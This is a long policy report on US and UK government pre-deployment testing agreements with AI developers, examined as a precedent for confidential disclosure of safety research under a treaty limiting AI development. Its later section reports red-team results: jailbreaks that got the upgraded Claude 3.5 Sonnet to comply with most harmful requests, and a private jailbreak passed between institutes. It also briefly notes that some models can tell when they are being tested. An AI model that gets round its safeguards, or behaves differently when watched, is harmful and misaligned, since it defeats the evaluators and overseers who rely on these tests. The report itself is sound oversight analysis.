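# Government testing agreements with AI developers as a model for confidential disclosure of safety research

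## Why confidential disclosure is proposed for AI safety research

Under a government testing agreement, a company that builds advanced AI lets a state body examine a model before the public can use it. The United States and Britain each have such a body, and since 2024 leading developers have given both of them early access on terms that keep most of the findings private. If governments ever agreed to limit dangerous AI development, they would need some way to check the research they still allowed, and private reports to an official recipient are one option. The testing agreements are the closest practical precedent for such reporting.

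No international agreement limiting AI development is in force, and none looks close. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed only to hold talks, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen two months later, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but that agreement does not cover research.

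Interest in a slowdown has grown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for companies to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Stokel-Walker noted in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that the heads of several rival laboratories back the idea but are not helping to fill in the details. Those details include what work researchers could continue during a slowdown.

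### What an exemption would have to cover

Exempt research is safety, defensive or evaluation work that an agreement limiting AI development would still allow. Some exemption is almost unavoidable because a limit cannot work without such research. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from US Congress members Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposes a pause on advanced AI development and a new federal agency to monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Their summary of the bill lists no research exemption, but someone would still have to design the agency's tests and try them on capable models.

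The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) depends even more on safety research. The writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours a halt, and they concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. One condition they suggest for lifting the halt is years of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, so the halt would have no obvious end if safety research stopped.

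The draft treaty also shows how much an exemption might permit. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs while it adjusts a model, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The treaty's technical body could still authorise exceptions, including training above the upper limit, for activities such as safety evaluations. A developer who wanted to keep building stronger models would therefore have good reason to describe the work as evaluation.

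A company's claim that its work is safety testing might be hard to refute. Suppose the company wants to know whether its model could automate AI research. Simply asking the model questions would probably understate what it can do, so the evaluators train it further on relevant tasks and look for the prompts and tools that produce its best performance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects tests of this ability to include such training. A team trying to make the model better at AI research would do much the same. The two projects differ mainly in what happens to the improved model afterwards, so an inspector who arrives halfway through would see only the work they have in common.

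The size of an experiment also does not show how important it is. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, a type of data-centre chip. Eight of these chips cost roughly a quarter of a million dollars at the 2025 prices given by Scher and colleagues. Large projects leave traces in electricity use and chip purchases, but much consequential research does not, so somebody has to look at the research itself.

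It is also unclear what that person should look for. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines a project as part of the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This definition works better for a university department than for a treaty, because code does not reveal aims and anyone can claim a good one. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead restricts research based on its effects. It covers research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or that would undermine verification. Effects can at least be observed, but only later. Scher acknowledges that predicting what a piece of research will lead to is inherently difficult, and that this weakens any scheme in which researchers register their plans in advance.

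The hard cases are limited to general-purpose research close to the frontier. The draft does not restrict applications such as programs that read medical scans, which look nothing like an attempt at superintelligence. It classes some of the frontier research as "controlled", meaning the work may continue as long as a review body can see it. This leaves open how much of that research people outside the review body should see.

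### Publish, withhold, or disclose in confidence

If every exempt project had to publish its methods and results, any competent scientist could check whether the work was as described. Rival governments would not have to rely on each other's word or an inspector's, and any abuse of the exemption would be exposed to the people best able to recognise it.

The objection is that spreading some true information does harm, a risk known as an information hazard. In their treaty draft, Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year as methods improve. Their threshold for forbidden training runs, 10²⁴ FLOP, is one hundred times their threshold for unmonitored ones. If the trend continued, a model that now takes a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could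 then train it without telling the authorities. Restricting research is meant to prevent this. If an exempt project found a more efficient training method and published it, it would speed up the trend even if its purpose was honest.

Safety methods can also be misused, since a technique that makes a model obey its operator more precisely helps malicious operators as well as careful ones. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a trade-off in which some progress against uncontrolled AI may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by people, and proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of that risk. *Position* (2026), whose full title warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, also raises concerns about deliberate misuse. Neither paper concludes that the research should stop. The proposed assessment would make researchers think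 about misuse, but if it appears in the same paper as the method, the method is already public.

Research on enforcement is a small example of the problem. Scher acknowledges that a catalogue of ways to detect banned research could help people evade detection, but judges the added danger small and publishes it. That judgement seems reasonable for a survey of general ideas. It would be much more worrying if the paper described a specific flaw in a working inspection system, yet the author alone would still decide whether to publish.

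A developer that publishes nothing avoids the hazard, but it alone would then decide which of its projects counted as safety work, and nobody outside could contest the label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild form of this problem today. When developers let outsiders examine non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The problem would be worse between states. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and there is little reason to think that either would be more trusting of a closed laboratory that claimed to be doing evaluations.

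Under confidential disclosure, a developer gives information to a named recipient, who may use it for a stated purpose but may not publish it freely. Someone outside the company then sees enough to challenge the safety label, while only a few people see the details that would help an imitator. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. For AI, they suggest full reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Besides the hazards, they argue that much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential for commercial or security reasons, and that much of it means little without an expert to interpret it.

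Confidential disclosure shifts the need for trust from the developer to the recipient. The recipient must be skilled enough to recognise capability research disguised as safety research, independent enough to say so, and able to keep the material from leaking. A government recipient may also have its own uses for what it learns. For example, a report on a model's ability to break into computers may go to a state that breaks into computers itself. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly so that oversight does not depend entirely on governments' expertise and agility, but companies often pay the auditors who examine them. Whether confidential disclosure is a real check or only a more respectable form of secrecy depends on details like these.

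### Government institutes and what they can see

A government AI institute is a public body whose technical staff study and test advanced models. The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Other countries soon followed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists an international network that also included Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union's AI Office. Belfield observed that, until shortly before the paper, governments learned of a new model when its maker announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner.

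In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before the developer releases it. The developer typically gives the testers temporary access to a late version of the model. The testers set it tasks in areas of concern, such as cyberattack or biology, and try to get past its safeguards (the refusals and filters meant to stop harmful answers). They then report to the developer, who can make changes before launch. Belfield expected the institutes' tests to cover dangerous capabilities, effects on society, security and loss of human control.

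How much the testers can learn depends on their access. With the least access, they use the model as a customer would, typing requests and reading replies. This takes few resources and reveals few secrets, but a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked on that attempt, not whether the model could have done the task.

A reduced-safeguard model has some or all of its refusals and filters removed so that testers can measure abilities these safeguards might otherwise hide. Such a model is also more useful to a criminal than anything the company means to sell, so both the company and the government have reason to restrict access to it.

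Internal documents show what outsiders cannot learn by prompting a model, including how the company trained it, what the company's own tests found, and what managers knew when they approved its release. Brundage and colleagues would add staff interviews and records of how a company divides its computing power. They suggest protecting the most sensitive items by showing them on site to a few members of the audit team under strict non-disclosure terms. Arms inspectors use a related approach called managed access, whose rules let them check a fact while the site shields unrelated secrets.

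The deepest form of access is to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy, including a thief, can run the model without the company's knowledge, retrain it and study its internal workings. Belfield thought that independent testing might eventually require access to weights, but also judged in 2024 that no company's security was likely to stop a cybercrime syndicate or a disloyal employee. An institute that stored copies would give such attackers a second target.

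These levels of access can't be neatly ranked by how useful they are for checking exempt research. A tester with the weights of a finished model may still not know which experiments led to it, while a few pages of internal planning could reveal whether a "safety" project was meant to make the next model stronger. Scher notes that evaluators also lack techniques that work well on models able to tell when they are being tested, and concludes that surprising results can only prompt further investigation. Documents can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the upper two not yet feasible.

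### Six questions for every case

Arrangements that all go by the name of confidential disclosure can differ in almost everything that matters, and six questions bring out the differences.

1. Whom does the arrangement bind, and how firmly? A statute can compel a company. A memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of how two parties mean to cooperate, usually gives neither side anything to enforce in court.
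2. What triggers disclosure? It may be a planned release, an accident, a discovery or a measured level of ability. In the United States, a covered frontier model is one that passes the classified threshold for review under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. A trigger tied to release would miss research that never becomes a product.
3. What does the developer hand over? The answer may be any of the levels of access above, or only a written account of the developer's own findings.
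4. Who sees it? One office might keep the material to itself or share it with other agencies and allied governments. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass everything it received to both the United States and China, unfiltered.
5. What may the recipient do with it? Some recipients can only advise. Others might delay a release, warn the operators of vulnerable systems or put the knowledge to work for their own state.
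6. What does the public learn, and when? A full report lets outsiders judge the testers as well as the developer. A bare statement that testing took place lets them judge neither.

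## The access agreements of 2024

British ministers secured promises of early access to AI models before agreeing with the companies on what "access" meant. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. About three weeks after the meeting, Sunak announced that the companies would give Britain "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. His staff had negotiated that wording with the companies, but not the technical details. They did not know whether Britain would receive the models' weights, or whether the models would run on government computers secure enough for questions about classified weapons information. The companies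 might instead send only a link to a model on their own servers, where they could watch the testers.

British officials asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. The companies had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and giving them to one government would have invited the same request from many others, democratic or not. Officials soon decided that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

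The companies and the government testers made more progress on who could watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company able to see the questions could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of the models and used harmless substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. The government could therefore keep its questions confidential, while the companies kept their model weights.

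At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' decision to deepen Britain's "privileged access" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The official text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much looser. The leaders of ten countries, the European Union and most of the large Western developers recognised the importance of working together on testing. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be available, if they could do so safely.

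Nothing in that text obliges a company to give access to a particular model, at a particular time or to a particular depth. The phrase about models developed within a government's own country also gave Britain little claim on models built in California. China had signed the summit's general declaration a day earlier but is not a party to the testing text. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, could not tell at the time whether the deal was voluntary or binding.

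In February 2024 UK AISI reported that companies had agreed at Bletchley to government testing before release, and that this testing had begun. In May, however, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safety first?* (2024), which cited recent reporting that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the early access it requested to their latest models. That same month UK AISI described "real engagement" from the leading companies and mentioned one frontier model it had tested before deployment.

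Both accounts could be true. "Engagement" may mean only that talks were going on, and one tested model roughly fits the claim that one developer in four had given access. That model may have been Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before release, and two people with knowledge of the test said it found no significant new risks.

It is harder to say whether the other developers broke a promise, because no published text sets out what they had promised. Sources even differ on which companies were involved. TIME names the three whose leaders met Sunak in Downing Street, while the Ada Lovelace Institute lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. A critic could fairly complain that developers had not done what the prime minister said they would, but could not cite a clause they had breached.

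The British institute's next known success came in June 2024, when Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that the institute had tested the new model before release and passed its results to the US institute. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure rare and wrote that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were understood to have supplied models so far.

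The public learned little about the test. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quoted Anthropic's technical documentation, which described the version tested as "near-final". The post inferred that the testers had only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would otherwise have said so, and noted that Anthropic had described its techniques for getting round refusals as internal. This inference relies on what Anthropic didn't say and could be wrong. If it is right, the model's refusals may have prevented the testers from seeing some of its abilities.

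### The partnership between the two institutes

The U.S. and UK governments could share the test results because they had signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, presented it as following through on the Bletchley commitments. The UK government published a summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), instead of the full text. According to the summary, the institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They also intended to share information across all their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

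The word "contracts" could matter a great deal to a developer. If a company's contract with one institute forbids that institute to share the company's material, the partnership does not override it. The joint test that the governments promised was also easy to arrange, because testing a public model requires no company's permission. The official summary does not mention shared access to models, but UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists it among the terms.

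It is not public whether Anthropic had to approve the transfer of the June results, but the company announced the transfer itself, so it presumably did not object. The case therefore shows that two close allies can share findings when the developer is willing. It is not evidence of what would happen with an unwilling developer or between governments that distrust each other. The United States and Britain later renewed the partnership in a wider technology pact (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*), which includes plans to work on measurement standards and advanced capabilities and to exchange staff.

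### What is known about the American memoranda

The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) planned for the institute to test frontier models directly, looking first for abilities that could threaten national security, and to share feedback with developers. The institute needed access to the developers' models to do this. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

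Under each memorandum, the institute was to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. NIST did not publicly explain which models counted as major or how long before release the access would start. Because access depended on a planned release, a developer that kept a model for its own researchers would apparently not have had to share it, which is a weakness of any agreement tied to release.

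TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted these voluntary memoranda with SB 1047, a California bill then under debate that carried penalties for violations. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the memoranda still went further than the general safety commitments 16 companies had already made to the White House, because officials could now examine the models.

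NIST's announcement does not specify how deep that access goes, and it does not mention weights, reduced-safeguard models or internal documents. When the two institutes later tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, they had what NIST called a limited period of access. The memoranda also provided for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. This joint research is the part of the agreements closest to confidential disclosure of safety research, because a company can hardly work with outsiders on reducing a risk without revealing some of its own methods. Nothing public shows how much either company revealed.

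NIST planned to advise the developers on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration" with the British institute, whose staff would presumably need to see some of the findings. It is unclear whether the British staff could also use the models under the American memoranda. The US institute's announced role was advisory. NIST mentioned no power to delay a release, and the developers were apparently free to ignore the advice.

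In Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, a NIST spokesperson said the agency was withholding the memoranda from the public because of "commercial sensitivities". No version appears to have been released since, and NIST has renegotiated the agreements, as it disclosed in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to keep a model's details private, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules for handling them. A competitor would gain little from learning whether the institute may pass results to an intelligence agency, or whether the company can veto publication. The agreements may contain release plans or technical arrangements that a rival would like to see, but NIST could have blacked those out. Because NIST published none of the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that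 gives late or shallow access has broken its agreement or is complying with it.

### The memoranda that Britain published

Britain has since published three memoranda with developers. They are wider in scope than the American ones and, on testing, surprisingly thin.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) provides for continued research with the British institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but has no terms on access to models. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) provides that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, but it also has no clause on access before release.

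The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published in December, is the most specific of the three. Google DeepMind agreed to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models for joint research, and to exchange information about their capabilities, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum runs for 36 months and, like the other two, is voluntary and not legally binding.

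*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind's own announcement, describes the research side more fully. It reports that the company had worked with the institute on testing since November 2023 and would now share proprietary models, data and ideas with it. The planned topics include ways to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which is work that an agreement limiting AI development would probably exempt. The arrangement comes closer to disclosing safety research in confidence than anything NIST announced in 2024. But the company chooses what to share, so it can leave out any project it would prefer to keep hidden.

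None of the three published texts covers where the models run, who may read the results or what happens if the two sides disagree. Each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts on these matters. If such contracts exist, they may well contain the terms that outsiders would most like to compare with the American ones.

The memoranda also do not reveal which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the government that it gave no "running commentary" on such matters, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute aimed to publish results where possible. Outside observers therefore cannot check whether a developer is honouring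 the published terms.

The British texts show that the government examining these companies' models is also a prospective customer and wants their investment, which bears on its independence as a recipient. Google DeepMind's memorandum also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. OpenAI's covers possible investment in British data centres. Google DeepMind's text includes an assurance that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future competitions for contracts. That is a sensible protection for public purchasing, but British leaders still have good reason, as TIME described, not to antagonise companies able to expand or withdraw a local industry.

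### TRAINS and the other American agencies

On 20 November 2024, less than three months after NIST announced the August memoranda, the US institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The institute chairs the taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), and from the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories. The Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also joined. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

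The members lend specialists and equipment, help to develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Their work covers subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattack and conventional military capabilities. There is a strong case for involving them, because the Energy Department's laboratories know far more about nuclear weapons than a measurement agency does, and a company cannot easily test for dangers that governments keep classified. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* similarly says that AI institutes in general can draw on national security information that developers lack.

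The arrangement also spares companies from negotiating with each agency separately. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 on AI and national security made the US institute the main point of contact for companies on model testing, according to NIST, and required it to coordinate classified tests with other agencies.

It is less clear how much the other agencies see. NIST said in May 2026 that evaluators from across government may take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and describes TRAINS itself as the group that evaluates the models. Testing a reduced-safeguard model directly gives an agency considerably more access than reading a summary of a test. Because the August 2024 memoranda remain unpublished, outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI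 had agreed in advance to the other agencies' involvement.

That may be tolerable for American companies, but it would be a much bigger obstacle for an international channel. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, and NIST also gave the taskforce the purpose of maintaining American leadership in AI. A Chinese developer asked to report its safety research to an office with these partners would reasonably fear that it was briefing a rival.

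### Access that nobody can enforce

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its main criticism of voluntary testing three months before the American memoranda, but the argument also applies to them. It compares AI models with medicines. A drug company must give regulators evidence that a product is safe and effective, and the regulators can keep it off the market. By contrast, a government AI institute cannot block a model or set conditions for its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that testing is only meaningful when the law gives someone the power to approve a product before it reaches the market.

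They add that a developer that grants access can still control what the testers learn. It may give them one version of a model and release another with different safeguards, so the results may not apply to the product people use. Testers who can only send prompts also cannot inspect the training data. The writers therefore want British law to require developers to provide access to models, data and documents, and to let officials stop dangerous releases. Britain could make compliance a condition of selling to its nearly 70 million people.

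Later events support much of this criticism. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers used an open letter in 2025 to accuse the company of breaking a separate promise to publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules before taking office in 2024, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites reports of a planned bill to give companies' voluntary commitments legal force. Yet the memorandum with Google DeepMind, signed well into Labour's term, was still voluntary.

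Testing seems to have value even when the testers have no power to block a release. A company has its own reasons to fix a flaw they report, including its reputation and the cost of a later accident. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that the August 2024 agreement would strengthen the company's ability to find and reduce risks. The testers' lack of authority matters when a finding is expensive to act on, or when a developer expects a bad finding and doesn't invite them.

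Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that developers would not have handed over unreleased models on other terms. The dispute over weights is the best evidence for this. Britain asked for more than the companies would give, relations grew strained, and officials concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more than winning the dispute. Britain also has little jurisdiction over firms based mainly in the United States. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that Britain's institute had nevertheless tested 16 models by November 2024 without any statutory powers. TIME counted at least three frontier models that the institute had tested before launch.

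That record shows that voluntary access can produce real tests, which an unpassed law could not, but it does not show that compulsion would have failed. The companies turned down a foreign government that could not legally compel them, and the United States, where most of them are based, was in a stronger position. Developers may also have found voluntary testing attractive partly because the alternative looked worse. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the August agreement, he stressed that such testing should happen at the national level, which TechRepublic interpreted as a criticism of California's bill. Irving told TIME that a purely voluntary regime made it hard to avoid depending on good relations with developers.

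An agreement limiting AI development would give governments more bargaining power. In 2024 a developer could refuse the institutes access and still release its model. Under a limiting agreement, a developer that wanted an exemption would have to apply for it, and officials could withhold permission for the research until they had seen enough of it. The drafters would then have less reason to copy the voluntary terms of 2024, provided that governments could detect developers that did the research secretly without applying.

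## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Within four months of the American memoranda, the US and British institutes had jointly tested two unreleased models and published long technical reports on them. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. The reports are the best public evidence of how testers used the access governments had negotiated and how much they shared.

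### Access of unknown length

The institutes shared their initial findings with each developer before it released its model, and told the public afterwards. The dates below come from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Step | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
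| Testers' access begins | Date not public | Date not public |
| Developer receives initial findings | Before 22 October 2024 | Before 5 December 2024 |
| Developer releases the model | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes publish their results | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Delay from release to publication | 28 days | 13 days |

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say in their technical report on Claude that they had access for "a limited period", but don't give the number of days. Their technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) uses the same vague phrase. The opening of the Claude report and the model's version name both date the release to 22 October, though one passage in the report mistakenly gives 10 October. NIST announced its memorandum with Anthropic on 29 August, so if the American testers' access depended on it, they had Claude for less than eight weeks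 before release, and possibly for much less.

Staff spent part of that time preparing. They ran draft versions of the tests on practice tasks, checked the results for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was, and fixed their prompts and software before running the full set. With o1, some problems remained after the full run, so the testers made more repairs and ran everything again.

The trouble was partly that OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1, which often failed to call software tools correctly or to format its answers properly. It also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version. The testers added simple ways for it to recover from errors, and they made no claims about any other version of o1. On one British set of tasks involving tools that might be faulty, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview, which OpenAI had released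 in September. The testers do not explain the gap, but the early version's defects seem a more likely cause than a real loss of ability.

Neither technical report mentions access to weights or to the developer's training records. However, the American testers had a version of the upgraded Claude with reduced safeguards, which they mention only in an appendix. They used it to grade answers, because a model with normal safeguards might refuse to grade the most harmful ones. The Claude report does not indicate that they also used it to measure Claude's abilities in biology or hacking.

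That would have been an obvious use for it, since a model's refusals can hide its abilities. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* had acknowledged this in June 2024. Refusals may have been a small problem in the American tests, whose questions mostly resemble ordinary research or security exercises, but they would be a more serious one in tests that openly ask for help with a weapon.

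### What the testers measured

Both exercises covered cyberattack, biology, and software and AI development. The institutes ran separate tests and helped each other interpret the results. In many tests, the model worked as an agent. It proposed an action, such as a computer command, and the testers' software carried it out and returned the result. The model then chose its next step, and this continued until it finished the task or ran out of steps.

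To test cyberattack skills, the American testers used Cybench, a public set of 40 competition challenges that involve breaking into a practice system or cracking a code to find a hidden string. They gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The British testers used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Their experts rated the challenges by difficulty, using levels such as "technical non-expert", which could describe a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", which means someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

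The tests of AI development are the most relevant to an agreement limiting such development, because they measure whether a model could help build its successors. The American testers chose nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public collection in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning program, such as one that identifies sea creatures in photographs. They scored results on a scale where the unimproved program was 0% and the best human result was 100%. The British testers set tasks such as repairing broken servers and answering questions that required web research.

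| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British cyber tasks, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British cyber tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

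Neither model was far ahead of those already available to the public. The clearest exception was in cryptography, where o1 solved three Cybench challenges that no other model had solved. None of the models solved a challenge that had taken the first successful human team more than 75 minutes.

These scores are now out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the time of the report. In 2026, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

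Even at the time, the smaller differences between scores meant little. Only 13 or 14 of the British cyber tasks were at apprentice level, so one more success raised a model's score by about seven points. The upgraded Claude scored 36% on the apprentice tasks in the November report and 46% in the December one, and the testers gave no reason for the change. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49% over the same period, after the American testers had doubled the number of attempts and changed the limits on each one. The December report lists o1's apprentice score as 46% in its key findings but 36% in the detailed results and the public summary, a discrepancy at least as large as most of the gaps between models.

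In biology, only the American results are public. They come from LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Human specialists with doctoral-level training had answered the same questions. With software tools, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than the specialists on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them on reading tables but was well behind on cloning experiments, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. o1 also matched the specialists on tables, and it matched them on the 33 cloning questions when the testers took its most common answer from 20 attempts.

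The multiple-choice format may have inflated the models' scores. When the American testers removed the answer options from 200 of the sequence questions for the o1 exercise, scores generally fell. Many of o1's mistakes were small, such as giving a DNA fragment's length as 380 units when the answer was 379. More importantly, the biology tests covered practical research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons. The American testers acknowledged this and wrote that they remained uncertain what o1's abilities meant for real-world risk.

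### Safeguards, tested on one model

The firmest finding in either report concerned Claude's safeguards. The British testers had developed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, against the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they tried it unchanged on the upgraded model. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied 78% of the time on a single attempt, and it complied with 98% of the requests at least once in five attempts. When the testers had the model act as an agent on harmful tasks, another simple attack raised its compliance from 13% to 84%.

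The American testers reached a similar result by a different method, scoring the helpfulness of the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers received the lowest score. At least half of the answers scored 4 or 5 with each of the four jailbreaks they tried. The British testers concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and both teams noted that other public AI systems had the same weakness.

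One of the four jailbreaks in the American tests was the British institute's private one. The British institute had therefore given its American counterpart a working method of getting past a commercial model's safeguards, which is far more sensitive than test scores. Governments sharing safety research confidentially would have to exchange similar material, and here two close allies did so. The published reports hide the details of all the jailbreaks behind labels such as "Known Attack #1", so readers could learn how weak the safeguards were without learning how to defeat them.

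The o1 exercise did not cover safeguards, and the testers do not explain why. The early version they tested lacked some of the planned protections, so testing its safeguards might have told customers little about the product they would use. But the omission also left the public without a government check on OpenAI's own assessment. In the o1 system card, which describes the model and the company's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) called the o1 models its "most robust models to date" and reported large improvements against jailbreaks.

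### What remained private

The British institute withheld its biology findings from both reports "at this time" and gave no reason. The findings may have been hazardous, or publishing them might have exposed questions that the institute wanted to use again. Either would be a reasonable ground for secrecy, but outsiders can't tell whether the reason was one of these or another, such as an objection from the developer.

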